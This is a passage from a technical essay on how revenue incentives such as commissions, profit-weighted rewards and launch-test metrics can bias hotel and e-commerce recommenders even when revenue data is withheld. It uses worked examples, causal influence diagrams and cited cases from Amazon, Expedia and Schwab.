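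The items shown beside a product also affect whether users choose it. *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (2025) distinguishes overexposure, where a site shows some items more often, from competition, where some items tend to appear beside popular or unpopular alternatives. A deployer's own product may look attractive because the old ranking surrounded it with poor rivals. Dividing by the chance that users view its position does not remove that advantage, but models of how people choose among the displayed options can reduce it.

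Many companies estimate the effect of position from ordinary logs with a two-tower model. One neural network scores an item from its features, and a second estimates the effect of its position. The site then ranks items using only the first. *Unidentified and Confounded?* (Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke, 2025) showed that this method works only if the same items, or items with similar features, appear in different positions. Otherwise, raising the estimated appeal of every item at one position and lowering the estimated effect of that position by the same amount would leave the predictions unchanged.

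Withholding data can itself disrupt this method. Hager and colleagues, one of whom works at Booking.com, showed that the estimates become biased when the old ranking used information about users' preferences that the new model lacks, for example through business rules. In one simulation, the old ranker used 136 features and the new model only 100. The new model estimated the effect of position incorrectly, and its error grew as the old ranking became less random.

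Commission could be one of the missing features. Suppose high-commission hotels are a little less appealing than their other features suggest, and the old ranking put them on top. They would then get fewer clicks than the model predicts, so the model would underestimate how much the top position increases clicks and correct for too little of it. Hager and colleagues reduced this kind of error by giving more weight to items in positions where they rarely appeared, but this did not help when the old order was completely fixed. A deployer therefore has to randomize part of its display, or let the engineers who correct the labels use commission data that the ranking model never receives.

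Even if the labels are perfect, the old ranking still affects the inputs. Suppose two hotels are equally good, but one has 400 reviews and the other has 200 because the old ranking promoted the first for years. If better hotels generally have more reviews, an accurate model will give review count a positive weight and rank the promoted hotel higher. The deployer could divide each hotel's review count by the number of times it displayed the hotel, or leave the count out of the model.

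*Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025), a research review, reports that most evaluations of mitigation methods cover a single round of training, and that some methods that work at first later fail in simulations with many rounds. A deployer that removes an old tilt should therefore repeat the swap experiment after retraining.

### Outcomes that contain revenue

Better exposure data can't remove the bias from a label that measures money. Suppose a site trains its model to predict order value, and two equally good hotels cost €100 and €200 a night. Of the travellers who view either hotel, 10% book one night. Even after a perfect correction for position, the average order value per viewer is €10 for the first hotel and €20 for the second. If both pay 15% commission, the site earns €1.50 and €3 per viewer, so ranking by order value puts the hotels in the same order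 as ranking by commission. More bookings would only make the €10 and €20 estimates more precise.

Order value reflects guests' preferences as well as revenue, because people pay more for rooms they like better. A guest may buy a paid upgrade because the larger room is worth the price, or because the site made the basic room hard to find. Both labels mix U with R, so training on either is close to making revenue a deliberate target.

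The deployer can repair this by changing the label. If the logs record bookings and prices separately, it can use only who booked what and correct that record for exposure. Ratings after the stay would be closer to user value, though fewer guests leave them. A combined score is harder to repair. Fliggy's hotel index, for instance, includes total sales, and removing them would require rebuilding the index from its separate indicators.

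### Ratings written to company guidelines

Rankers can also learn from results that people judge by hand. These labels don't depend on clicks, but they may still depend on which items an earlier ranking showed. Joachims and colleagues explain that experts can't judge everything, so they usually judge only the most promising items, and developers treat the rest as irrelevant. If a tilted ranking selects the items for judging, a good hotel that pays little may count as irrelevant even though no one looked at it. The deployer can fix this by drawing items for judging at random with known probabilities and weighting the ratings accordingly.

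The instructions to the raters are a separate source of bias. If a shop's guidelines tell raters to add half a star when the shop's own delivery service carries the item, a rating of such an item combines its value to the user, the bonus and the rater's individual error. Averaging more ratings reduces the error but not the bonus. Checking whether raters agree wouldn't reveal the bonus either, because they all follow the same rule.

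The bonus may be justified if the shop's deliveries are more reliable. To find out, the shop could have a second group rate a random sample of the same items under instructions that don't mention who delivers them. It could then compare both sets of ratings with what customers report after delivery. If customers are no happier with the shop's own deliveries, the shop has to change the guidelines and correct or replace the old ratings before it trains another model on them.

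## Objectives and launch tests that reward revenue

A model that is never given commission figures as input can still learn which items earn the deployer more, if the deployer uses commission as its reward. For example, suppose a model chooses which of two items to show each visitor. Each item sells to 10% of the people who see it, and the deployer earns $5 from a sale of the first and $15 from a sale of the second. The model's inputs identify the items but contain neither amount. At first it shows both equally often, and its reward for each display is the commission that display earns. After 1,000 displays of each, its rewards total about $500 for the first item and $1,500 for the second. It therefore estimates that a display is worth $0.50 for the first and $1.50 for the second, and from then on it promotes the second.

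The $1.00 gap has a standard error of only about $0.15, so chance is unlikely to hide it. The learner would favor the second item even if shoppers liked it much less, until its purchase rate fell below 3.3%, a third of the first item's. Correcting for position bias wouldn't help, because the learner gave both items the same exposure.

In reinforcement learning, a model tries different choices and adjusts toward those that earn more reward. *Reinforcement Learning to Rank in E-Commerce Search Engine* (2018) describes a version for Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site. The expected price of a sale from a page of results is usually unknown beforehand, so the method uses the actual price of each completed sale as the reward. A platform that takes the same percentage of every sale could use this method to train a ranker toward higher commissions for itself without giving the ranker any commission data.

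*Value-aware Recommendation based on Reinforced Profit Maximization in E-commerce Systems* (Pei, Lin and colleagues, 2019) also used sales value as the reward, for a recommender at Alibaba. The training program makes many copies of the model with small random changes to their parameters, estimates how much sales value each copy's ranking would have collected, and shifts the model toward the copies that did best. In a one-week test on millions of users, sales value was 6.8% higher than with a neural network that already gave extra weight to expensive items in training. Clicks rose by only 0.4%, so nearly all of the gain came from more expensive purchases, more purchases per click or both. Price was one of the model's inputs, so the test doesn't show how well the method would work without it.

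### Formulas that include profit

Many published methods explicitly include profit in the ranking. The simplest in the survey by De Biasio and colleagues multiplies a user's predicted interest in an item by the profit on it. If the prediction is a purchase probability, the result is the expected profit from showing the item, which is the same quantity that the learner in the example found by trial and error.

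Expedia researchers used a more flexible version. In *A Multi-Objective Learning to re-Rank Approach to Optimize Online Marketplaces* (Nguyen, Dines and Krasnodebski, 2017), a hotel's score is equivalent to

u × p^α × (m/p)^β,

where u is the predicted chance of a booking, p is the price and m is Expedia's margin in money, so that m/p is the margin as a share of the price. If α and β are both 1, the score is the expected margin. If both are 0, only the chance of a booking counts. The exponent β does the same job as λ in the tilted target. With β at 1, a hotel that pays 25% commission gets 2.5 times the score of an otherwise identical hotel that pays 10%. With β at 0.2, it gets 1.2 times the score.

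*PEETS* (2026), a ranker for products that travellers add to a ticket, instead multiplies the chances of a click and a purchase by a power of the logarithm of price. With an exponent of 1, a product that costs 1,000 yuan gets 1.5 times the boost of one that costs 100, whereas multiplying by price would give it ten times as much. *PEETS* also distinguishes transaction value from the platform's net revenue, which can depend on commissions, refunds and settlement rules.

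Other methods limit how far profit can move an item in the ranking. Some rank by profit only among items whose predicted relevance passes a threshold, and others require the new list to stay similar to the original. *StoBasket* (2026) refines how profit is calculated. If a customer replaces regular burger patties with the recommended premium ones, the seller gains only the difference between the two margins.

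A deployer can also pursue revenue by training on several labels at once. *Multi-Label Learning to Rank through Multi-Objective Optimization* (Mahapatra, Dong and colleagues, 2022), by a team mostly from Amazon, gives the example of a product search model trained on both product quality and purchase likelihood. The labels are combined to increase revenue, although neither is a margin.

Abdollahpouri and colleagues explain that multiplying purchase probability by profit is difficult because exact probabilities are much harder to predict than a good ranking, and because the probability changes with the profit, as higher prices put buyers off. They describe an alternative that uses profit mainly to separate items of similar relevance, which has the same effect as a small λ.

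### How much relevance the profit costs

Nguyen and colleagues measured the trade-off between margin and relevance on 1.5 million Expedia searches from 2016, with about 30 hotels in each. They used NDCG, a score that is higher when the desired items are nearer the top. Compared with Expedia's relevance-only order, their method raised the score for high-margin hotels by 16.7% and lowered the score for hotels that people clicked on or booked by 5.9%. An older method raised the margin score by the same amount but lowered the relevance score by 8.7%.

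The researchers measured these results on their training data, which they call a clear weakness, so the loss on new searches could be larger. But the clicks contain position bias from Expedia's own order, so any new order would look somewhat worse by that measure, even if its hotels were equally good.

In *Price and Profit Awareness in Recommender Systems* (2017), Jannach and Adomavicius simulated how accuracy changes as recommendations tilt further toward profit. They gave each film in the MovieLens-1M dataset a random profit averaging about $2, then moved the most profitable films into each user's top ten if the predicted rating passed a threshold. With a threshold of 4.5 out of 5, the average profit per user rose from about $2 to about $3, with almost no loss of accuracy. Lowering the threshold to 4 raised profit by more than 80% and reduced accuracy by less than 10%.

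That version assumes that every user buys something from the list. In a second version, the chance of a purchase fell with the predicted rating, from 10% at a rating of 5 to 4.7% at 4.5 and 2.2% at 4. A film rated 4 therefore had to earn about twice as much as one rated 4.5 to be worth showing instead. Profit was highest at a threshold of 4.5 and fell at lower thresholds, but every profit-aware setting reported still earned more than the $1.30 from ranking by relevance alone.

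So a deployer that wants only profit still has a reason to keep its recommendations fairly relevant. This protects users from poor recommendations that they recognize and refuse, but not from a more profitable item that is slightly worse and that they buy anyway. Jannach and Adomavicius also describe a field study of email recommendations in which the profit-maximizing strategy did not immediately reduce customers' trust. A deployer therefore can't count on complaints to reveal a moderate bias toward profitable items. A system with better average results can also give some users much worse ones, and *De-centering the (Traditional) User* (2025) recommends checking for this.

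### Margin in training and margin after scoring

A deployer can use profit margins when training the model or when adjusting the scores of a finished model. De Biasio and colleagues list 19 profit-aware studies that build profit into the model and 17 that adjust its output. Whether a promise to withhold revenue data has any effect depends on which method the deployer uses.

A site that applies margins afterwards needs the margin data every time it ranks something. Expedia's formula works this way, because m/p is part of the final score. If the deployer removes margins from the whole ranking system, including that last step, the adjustment stops. An auditor can easily detect the adjustment by changing one hotel's margin in a test copy of the system and checking whether the hotel's rank changes.

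A model trained using margins can favor high-margin items without receiving margin data afterward. In the opening example, each of the two items had 100 sales and 900 displays without a sale. Suppose a deployer trains a model to predict purchases but counts each $15 sale of the second item three times. The model predicts 10% for the first item, based on 100 sales in 1,000 cases, and 25% for the second, based on 300 weighted sales in 1,200 weighted cases. The output looks like a purchase probability, but the second item ranks higher although both sell equally well.

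The deployer could now delete every margin from the live site without changing the order of the hotels. The auditor's test would also miss the bias, because a hotel whose margin changes keeps its rank until the next training run. To detect the bias, the auditor would have to read the training code, or train a second model with equal weights and compare the rankings.

Engineers have reason to prefer this approach because it can save computing time. De Biasio, Jannach and Navarin (2024), in *Model-based approaches to profit-aware recommendation*, put profit directly into the training loss, the measure of error that training reduces. On three e-commerce datasets, their models balanced profit and relevance at least as well as re-ranking methods did, and produced recommendations faster because they didn't need a second step to reorder the results. A large site could therefore move its margins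 into training for speed alone, and a rule about the recommender's inputs would then not cover them.

### Amazon's search tests

Profit can also affect a ranking when it appears in neither the inputs nor the training objective, as in the Amazon case. People familiar with the company's internal discussions told The Wall Street Journal that Amazon's lawyers kept profit out of the search formula, so executives added it to the launch tests instead. The lawyers had cited the €2.42 billion fine that European regulators imposed on Google in 2017 for favouring its own comparison-shopping service in search results.

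The existing test metrics included unit sales and the dollar value of orders. Late in 2018 Amazon added "contribution profit", the money left from a sale after costs such as shipping and advertising. Engineers had to import profit data for every item sold, including shipping information from the warehouses. Amazon now used profit to judge every proposed change to the formula, although the formula itself did not include profit.

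One person who worked on the project called the resulting variables "proxies" for profit. They would correlate with Amazon's profitability, though an outside observer might not be able to tell, and they could also be good for customers. New variables still had to improve the other metrics, but a review committee had sent variables back to engineers when they lowered the profit score. The team had since added variables that raised it.

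In a statement printed in Search Engine Land's *Report alleges Amazon manipulating search results to boost its products, profit*, Amazon denied changing its ranking criteria and called profitability "just one metric and not in any way a key driver" of what it shows customers. It also told The Wall Street Journal that it doesn't automatically shelve unprofitable improvements, and that it had recently made items with same-day delivery easier to find even though this hurt profitability.

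Much of this is compatible with what the insiders said, since a metric can be used to test changes without being used to rank products. The disagreement is about how much the metric mattered. The same-day delivery example shows that a loss of profit did not always block a change, but one exception is little evidence of how often the committee rejected other changes for that reason. Amazon declined to discuss how its algorithm works internally.

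The report doesn't establish that Amazon's own brands benefited. It is plausible that they did, because Amazon designs them to be more profitable than competing items, but some outside brands and sellers may be even more profitable. Even the insiders could not say how much the new metric had helped Amazon's brands, and finding out requires auditing the rankings.

### A hundred candidate changes

A small calculation shows how strongly a launch test can influence a recommender. In this example, engineers propose 100 changes, none of which uses revenue data. Each change affects both users and profit. The two effects are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so each is as likely to be positive as negative.

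If the deployer releases every change that helps users, about 50 ship. The average of a standard normal variable when it is positive is √(2/π), or about 0.8, so the total gain for users is about 40. The expected effect on profit is zero, because the changes that raise profit and those that lower it cancel out on average.

Now the deployer also requires a gain in profit. Only about 25 changes pass both tests, and each adds an average of 0.8 to user value and 0.8 to profit, for a total of about 20 each. Users gain half as much as under the first rule, and the recommender moves steadily toward profit, although no engineer has given it a revenue input.

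The result depends on how the two effects are correlated. Better search results often increase sales, which would make the correlation positive. The correlation could be negative if most changes only shift sales between high-margin and low-margin items.

| Correlation between effects | Released if users gain | Released if users and profit both gain |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 50 changes: users +40, profit −20 | 17 changes: users +10, profit +10 |
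| 0 | 50 changes: users +40, profit 0 | 25 changes: users +20, profit +20 |
| +0.5 | 50 changes: users +40, profit +20 | 33 changes: users +30, profit +30 |

In every row, users lose as much from the profit requirement as the deployer gains in profit. They lose least where their interests and the deployer's mostly agree.

Every change that passes both tests helps users, so the deployer can truthfully report that each release made the recommender better for them. But users miss out on the improvements that the deployer rejected. An auditor would need the results of the failed tests, as well as the released changes, to detect that loss.

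In this example, requiring a gain on both measures serves users worse than a modest trade-off between them would, although it sounds safer. If the deployer releases any change for which the user effect plus half the profit effect is positive, about 50 changes ship, with a total gain of 36 for users and 18 for profit. About seven of those changes harm users, but the deployer can now release changes that help users a lot and slightly reduce profit, which the stricter rule would reject.

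The calculation so far assumes that the test measures user value correctly. Amazon's reported metrics, such as unit sales, are only indirect evidence of user value. If the user metric has a correlation of 0.5 with true user value and is unrelated to profit, the gain for users falls to 20 under the first rule and 10 under the second. The second rule still adds 20 to profit, so the tilt toward profit grows relative to the benefit for users.

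Engineers also learn what the committee approves. One of the people who spoke to The Wall Street Journal described the profit metric as "an incentive system for engineers to build features that directly or indirectly improve profitability". If the average proposed change came to raise profit by 0.5, a deployer that had dropped the profit requirement would still gain about 25 from the 50 changes it released. Deleting the metric also wouldn't remove the variables approved while it was in use.

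The process resembles the training method used by Pei and colleagues, in which a program makes random variations of a model and moves toward those that bring in more money. At a company with a profit metric, engineers supply the variations and the launch test selects among them. This selection is slower, but it can find proxies in the same way. In the invented shop, where most items with fast delivery have high margins, a proposal to give delivery speed more weight would probably raise profit and pass the test, even if nobody had checked how delivery speed and margin were related.

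### Revenue in the design of a product

A deployer's income can also shape a recommendation before any model ranks anything. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) brought such a case against three subsidiaries of the brokerage Charles Schwab over Schwab Intelligent Portfolios, a robo-adviser (an automated service that chooses investments for its clients). According to the SEC's summary, *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients About Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022), the service kept part of each portfolio in cash. Schwab moved that cash to its affiliated bank, which lent it out. Schwab kept the difference between the interest on the loans and the interest it paid to clients.

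From March 2015 to November 2018, Schwab said in its disclosures that it set the amount of cash through a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology". Its own data showed that under most market conditions the cash would earn clients less money for the same risk. Schwab advertised the service as free of advisory and hidden fees but didn't tell clients about this cost. Schwab's subsidiaries agreed to pay $187 million without admitting or denying the findings.

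In a response printed in Retirement Income Journal's *Robo-advice settlement costs Schwab $185 million*, Schwab said investors could choose to pay no advisory fee in return for letting it hold some of their money in cash. The company also said it did not hide that it earned revenue. Some investors may well prefer that arrangement to a fee, if they know its terms.

The response also says that the service recommended portfolios according to a client's goals, time horizon and risk profile. None of these is a revenue signal, so withholding revenue data from the step that matched clients to portfolios would have changed nothing. Schwab earned its money from the cash in the portfolios on offer. If a client held $10,000 of a $100,000 portfolio in cash, and the bank earned two percentage points more on its loans than it paid the client, Schwab would make $200 a year, however well the portfolio matched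 the client's answers. To detect the bias, an auditor would have to compare the portfolios with versions that held less cash. Schwab's internal analyses had already shown that the cash would usually leave clients worse off.

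## When withholding works, shown with causal diagrams

Withholding revenue data removes one path by which commission can affect the ranking, but others remain. Whether they matter depends on what the recommender is rewarded for and how much its remaining inputs reveal about commission. A causal influence diagram shows both, so a deployer can work out the likely effect of withholding before training the recommender.

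*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines a causal diagram as a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop. Each node stands for a decision, a utility (a quantity that the decision-maker tries to maximize) or a fact about the world. An arrow from a fact to a decision means that the decision-maker can observe that fact before choosing.

A diagram for a hotel site needs six nodes. The recommendation is the decision and the reward is the utility. The other four are the hotel's commission, its features, the traveller's outcome (how good the stay is) and the site's revenue. If the traveller always books the recommended hotel, the arrows are:

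- features → recommendation and commission → recommendation, because the model reads both;
- features → outcome and recommendation → outcome;
- commission → revenue and recommendation → revenue;
- outcome → reward and revenue → reward;
- features → commission, because large hotels, for instance, buy boosts more often.

Withholding deletes the arrow from commission to recommendation. It leaves in place both the path from recommendation through revenue to reward and the features that help predict commission. Setting λ to zero deletes the arrow from revenue to reward instead. The reward node must include everything that decides which model stays in use, so a launch test that counts profit also adds an arrow from revenue to reward.

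### When one variable adds nothing about another

The rule for reading these graphs is d-separation. Two variables are d-separated if the facts already known block every path between them, where a path may run with or against the arrows. Learning one variable then doesn't improve a prediction of the other made from those facts.

Suppose a boost raises a hotel's rank, and the higher rank brings in reviews. If the model's inputs include the hotel's past rank, adding the boost doesn't improve a prediction of the hotel's review count. Including a common cause has the same effect. Large hotels are more likely both to buy boosts and to have a gym, so a gym is evidence of a boost, but only when the inputs leave out the hotel's size.

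By contrast, knowing a common effect opens a path between its causes that was closed before. Boosts and good rooms both bring in reviews, so even if boosts and room quality are unrelated in general, they are related among hotels with the same number of reviews. A hotel that has 400 reviews and never bought a boost probably has good rooms, whereas a boost might explain another hotel's 400 reviews. A commission rate that is useless on its own for judging hotels can therefore become useful to a model that also has review counts.

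### Three incentive criteria

Everitt and colleagues proved a criterion for each of three kinds of incentive in diagrams with a single decision. Some choice of numbers for a diagram creates a given kind of incentive if and only if the diagram meets the criterion for that kind.

A variable has value of information if observing it before the decision would raise the best achievable reward. To test for this, we add an arrow from the variable to the decision. The diagram allows value of information exactly when the variable is then not d-separated from the reward, given the decision and everything else the model observes. Commission passes the test whenever revenue counts toward the reward, because nothing the model observes blocks the path from commission through revenue to reward.

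A response incentive exists for a variable if every optimal policy would change some of its decisions when that variable changes. The test first deletes the arrows into the decision from observations that have no value of information. The diagram allows a response incentive if a path that follows the remaining arrows leads from the variable to the decision. Withholding removes the direct arrow from commission to the recommendation. But if a boost raised a hotel's rank last year and the rank brought in reviews, a path still runs from commission through rank and reviews to the recommendation. This path can matter even when λ is zero, because review counts help predict how good a stay will be.

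A decision-maker has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if it can gain reward by influencing that variable. The diagram allows this incentive exactly when a path follows the arrows from the decision through the variable to the utility. Revenue lies on such a path as long as the deployer rewards it, even if the revenue data is withheld. *MONA* (2025) applies the same criterion to a training method for AI agents. An ordinary agent has an incentive to control all the later states its action can affect, while an agent trained to optimize one step at a time has an incentive to control only the current state. This method also works by changing the reward rather than hiding information.

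The tests for information and response can give opposite results. Everitt and colleagues imagine a university that predicts applicants' grades from their high school, where race affects which school a student attends. With the school as an input, the model's predictions respond to race, but adding race as an input would not improve them, because race adds no information about grades once the school is known. If the university removes the school from the inputs, the predictions stop responding to race, but adding race would now improve them.

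A hotel site that withholds commission data from its recommender can be in the same position. If the model uses hotel size, and size affects commission but commission doesn't affect size, there is no directed path from commission to the recommendation. An auditor who changes one hotel's commission will see no change in its rank. But commission still has value of information, and hotel size supplies part of that value.

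How a system uses such a feature depends on its objective. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two universities that both use applicants' choice of department to decide whom to admit. One wants the right number of students in each department, while the other covertly wants to change the balance of men and women. Both have the same inputs, but only the second has a reason to infer gender from the choice of department. Similarly, a site can use hotel size to help predict what travellers will enjoy or what hotels will pay.

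### The four cases

Suppose a site has two new hotels, A and B. The model uses their features to predict a user value of 70 points for A and 69 for B, and commissions of €18 and €22. The actual commissions are €15 and €25. In past data, each euro of commission above the predicted amount is associated with 0.2 extra points of user value, perhaps because owners who expect good reviews pay more to be seen early. λ is 0.5 where revenue counts.

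| Case | What an optimal recommender ranks by | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission visible, revenue unrewarded | User value predicted from features and commission | 69.4 | 69.6 |
| Commission visible, revenue rewarded | The same, plus half the real commission | 76.9 | 82.1 |
| Commission withheld, revenue unrewarded | User value predicted from features | 70 | 69 |
| Commission withheld, revenue rewarded | The same, plus half the predicted commission | 79 | 80 |

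When commission is visible and rewarded, B wins by 5.2 points, nearly all of it from the extra €10. Withholding commission data cuts B's lead to 1 point but doesn't eliminate it, because the features partly predict the difference in commission. If the deployer also stops rewarding revenue, A wins by 1 point, no matter how well the features predict commission.

B also ranks first, narrowly, when the model sees commission but isn't rewarded for it. The model then uses the high commission only as evidence that guests will like the hotel, which is correct on average, so this ranking does not reflect self-serving bias. An outsider who saw only the order would find B on top in three of the four cases and could not tell which of the three had produced the ranking.

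A large experiment suggests that revenue signals can be this kind of evidence. New products have few sales or reviews, so they are hard for a shop to judge. In *Advertising as Information for Ranking E-Commerce Search Listings*, Yang, Sahni and colleagues compared two ways of promoting new products in search results at JD.com, a Chinese online shop. Only one used how likely sellers were to advertise. Among 7.7 million users, that version led to 0.58% more orders, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The value of sales rose by 0.27%, which could easily be due to chance.

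Sellers pay JD.com for advertising, so a strict ban on revenue signals would have excluded this information. Orders are only a rough measure of user value, but the researchers also compared product categories after the experiment and found no detectable change in average star ratings where the shop had adopted the method. We can't tell the shop's motive from this result, because a deployer interested only in advertising income could make the same change. Sellers who notice that advertising lifts their unpaid rank will probably advertise more.

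That reaction by sellers also limits how long the evidence stays useful, since makers of mediocre products can pay for advertising too. *Designing an Online Retail Marketplace*, a game-theory analysis, found that advertising bids can reveal what sellers know about their products and so improve the unpaid results. But it also found that using bids this way makes sellers compete harder for advertisements, which discourages some from joining the platform. Under certain conditions, the platform does best by promising to limit how much advertising influences unpaid results.

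### Disparities that fair labels don't prevent

Withholding can even create an advantage for hotels that pay more. In *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions*, Ashurst, Carey and colleagues (2022) studied how a model can add a disparity that its training labels don't contain. They take the size of the gap between two groups' average predictions and subtract the size of the gap between the groups' average labels. A positive result means the model has introduced a disparity.

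In one of their examples, men and women do equally well on the final test of a music course. A model predicts the final result from an initial test that is biased: talented men always pass it, but talented women pass only 90% of the time. When the best model is trained with squared error and without data on gender, its average prediction is 0.04 higher for men than for women, although the labels have no gap. With gender as an input, the gap disappears. Failing the initial test is weaker evidence against a woman than against a man, so the model raises its prediction for women who failed from 0.10 to 0.14 and lowers it slightly for women who passed, from 0.905 to 0.903.

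Ashurst and colleagues proved that this works for squared error, cross-entropy and any other loss for which the best prediction is the average label. If the model takes the sensitive attribute A as an input, its best prediction is E[Y|X,A]. Within each group, those predictions average to E[Y|A], the group's average label. The model therefore reproduces any gap between groups in the labels without adding to it.

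Review counts can be biased in the same way as the test, since past promotion inflates them. If a site trains its model on honest ratings of each stay and includes boost data, the model can learn that 400 reviews at a boosted hotel are no stronger a sign of a good stay than 200 elsewhere. In this case, the deployer would reduce the bias by giving the model the revenue signal.

This remedy depends on labels that are free of revenue. Another example by Ashurst and colleagues shows what happens otherwise. Reviewers give degrees in maths and statistics 5 points each, but add a point for men and subtract one for women. Men make up 80% of the maths graduates and 20% of the statistics graduates. A model without data on gender gives maths 5.6 points and statistics 4.4. The average gap between men and women falls from 2 points to 0.72, or 36% of the original, which matches the remaining-share formula.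 Their measure counts this as a reduction of 1.28, although every statistics graduate now scores 1.2 points less than a maths graduate for an equally valuable degree. Supplying gender would restore the full 2-point gap. In the same way, giving commission data to a model with a tilted target restores the full tilt.

### How far this applies to a single top slot

Training with squared error produces a graded score, but a site often has only one top slot to fill. Ashurst and colleagues use a hiring example to show how much an all-or-nothing answer can matter. In it, 80% of male applicants have a maths degree and 20% have a statistics degree, while for women the shares are reversed. Maths graduates pass a test 51% of the time and statistics graduates 49%, so the pass rates of men and women differ by only 0.012. A model trained with squared error predicts 0.51 and 0.49, which keeps the gap at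 0.012. A model that must answer pass or fail, with the same penalty for every wrong answer, predicts that every maths graduate will pass and every statistics graduate will fail, which widens the gap to 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

Plecko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, give a more extreme case, in which a cut-off at 50% turns hiring rates of 49% and 51% into 0% and 100%. They attribute 2 points of the resulting 100-point gap to the original data and 98 to the cut-off. A cut-off can also shrink a gap, since groups with rates of 60% and 90% would both pass.

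A top slot has no fixed cut-off, because each hotel only has to beat the others in the search, but the gap between high- and low-commission hotels can be just as large. Suppose 80% of high-commission hotels and 20% of low-commission hotels have a feature that raises guests' chance of being satisfied from 49% to 51%. A search finds one hotel from each group, and the site shows the one with the higher score, choosing at random in a tie. Only the high-commission hotel has the feature in 64% of searches, only the low-commission hotel has it in 4%, and the remaining 32% are ties. The high-commission hotel therefore wins 80% of searches and the low-commission hotel wins 20%, again a gap of 0.6. Training with squared error doesn't prevent this, because showing only the highest-scoring hotel is still an all-or-nothing step.

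This gap isn't self-serving bias as long as the feature really does make guests happier, because a ranking by user value alone would produce it too. The trouble begins when the small difference in scores comes from revenue. Suppose commission originally gave a hotel 5 extra points and withholding cuts that to 2.5. How much this changes the top slot depends on how close the hotels are in user value:

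| Difference in user value between the two hotels | Wins with 5 extra points | Wins with 2.5 extra points | Wins with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread from −10 to +10 | 75% | 62.5% | 50% |
| Evenly spread from −2 to +2 | 100% | 100% | 50% |

Withholding removes half of the unfair wins in the market with large differences but none in the market with small ones, where 2.5 points change the winner as often as 5 do. In that market, a deployer could truthfully report that withholding had halved the influence of revenue on its scores, even though the same hotels still held the top slot in every search.

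Longer lists weaken the effect. *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (Singh and Joachims, 2018) describes a list of six job applicants in which three men have relevance scores of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78 and three women have 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. Sorting by relevance puts all the men first. With a standard discount for lower positions, the women still get about 36% of the total exposure, whereas they would get none if the list had only one slot.

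Singh and Joachims propose choosing at random among several orderings, with probabilities that keep the results as useful to users as possible for a given division of exposure. If one hotel satisfies 51% of guests and another satisfies 49%, splitting exposure evenly would mean one fewer satisfied guest per hundred searches than always favoring the first. Choosing at random among nearly tied options would also weaken any revenue advantage that remains after the revenue data is withheld.

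### The conditions

Suppose that the labels measure user value and that the recommender is optimal. Withholding then gives the same order as the best predictions of user value from the permitted features if, whenever hotel i has a higher predicted user value than hotel j,

E[U_i|X] − E[U_j|X] > λ(E[R_j|X] − E[R_i|X]).

A deployer can rely on withholding to work for any set of hotels only if λ is zero or the features predict the same commission for every hotel. In the diagram, this means that either revenue has no arrow to the reward, or commission is d-separated from the full set of permitted features. If those features include each hotel's identity, the second condition will almost never hold.

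| Does revenue count toward the reward? | What the data reveal | Effect of withholding |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Features don't predict commission | Sufficient |
| Yes | Features predict commission | Reduces the tilt but doesn't reliably remove it |
| No | Commission adds nothing about user value | Unnecessary for an optimal model |
| No | Commission adds something about user value | Harmful, because predictions get worse |

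Withholding can be useful even where the table marks it as unnecessary. Real models are not optimal, and one trained on limited data may pick up a chance correlation between commission and good ratings. Even an optimal model can favour the higher commission when two hotels tie on user value, because this loses no reward. Withholding the commission figure prevents the model from using it to break the tie.

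The diagram also has to be right. The deployer knows which inputs and rewards it chose, but it has to work out from data or experience how features, commission and quality affect one another. Everitt and colleagues add that the criteria don't measure how strong an incentive is, and that causal relationships that change over time are hard to represent in a diagram, as when each ranking affects the next round of data. An incentive that a diagram allows may be absent or tiny in practice. Ashurst and colleagues generated 1,000 random models that met their conditions for all-or-nothing predictions, and only 20% introduced a disparity above 0.01. The figure was 16% for squared error and similar losses.

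The way past data was collected can also make withholding harmful, at least for a time. Suppose hotel A buys boosts only during a local festival, when 20% of displays lead to a booking, compared with 5% on other dates. The old ranker showed A 900 times during the festival and 100 times on other dates. It showed hotel B, which is equally good, 100 times during the festival and 900 times on other dates. The logs therefore show a booking rate of 18.5% for A and 6.5% for B. A new model with no data on boosts or festival dates will rate A as almost three times as attractive as B. Boost data would let it compare the hotels on the same dates, when their booking rates are equal.

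Merkov, Rohde and colleagues (2025) simulated this kind of error in *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems*. When they dropped a feature that had guided the previous day's recommendations and also affected clicks, the new model chose worse items and the click rate fell. The problem disappeared a day later, once the model could train on logs from a ranker that didn't use the feature. But in an A/B test where both versions trained on shared logs, the version without the feature performed worse throughout the test. A deployer that withholds commission should therefore train the new model on that model's own logs as soon as there are enough of them.

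If commission helps to predict user value, travellers would do best with a recommender that uses it as an input but earns nothing from it. *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms* (Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020) reaches a similar conclusion about discrimination. In its model, a regulator should make companies that may discriminate disclose their algorithms, but should not otherwise restrict how they train them. The conclusion depends on that disclosure. Without it, an outsider cannot confirm that λ is zero, and a deployer that says it uses commission only as evidence of quality could be using it to raise its own income.

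## Methods that block the revenue path

A company can use its revenue data to remove revenue's influence on its recommender's rankings. Most methods for doing this come from research on discrimination, popularity bias or the manipulation of users, and researchers have mainly tested them on those problems. Several need revenue data in training, so a company that strictly promised to withhold that data from its recommender could not use them.

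### Holding revenue constant

The simplest correction is to train the model with revenue data, then set revenue to the same value for every item when ranking. Pope and Sydnor (2011) proposed this method in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* for models that set prices or determine eligibility for a service.

The deployer trains a model on the permitted features and the revenue signal together. Let m(x, r) be its prediction for an item with features x and revenue r. For ranking, the deployer averages the predictions over all the revenue values in the catalogue:

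score(x) = Σ P(r) × m(x, r),

where P(r) is the proportion of items with revenue r and the sum runs over every value of r. An item's own revenue no longer affects its score. The proxies lose their extra weight too, because a model that can read the margin has no reason to guess it from delivery speed.

Take the invented shop again, with λ at 1 and fast delivery worth 0.3 points to users, and suppose that the items are otherwise equally good. The scores are then:

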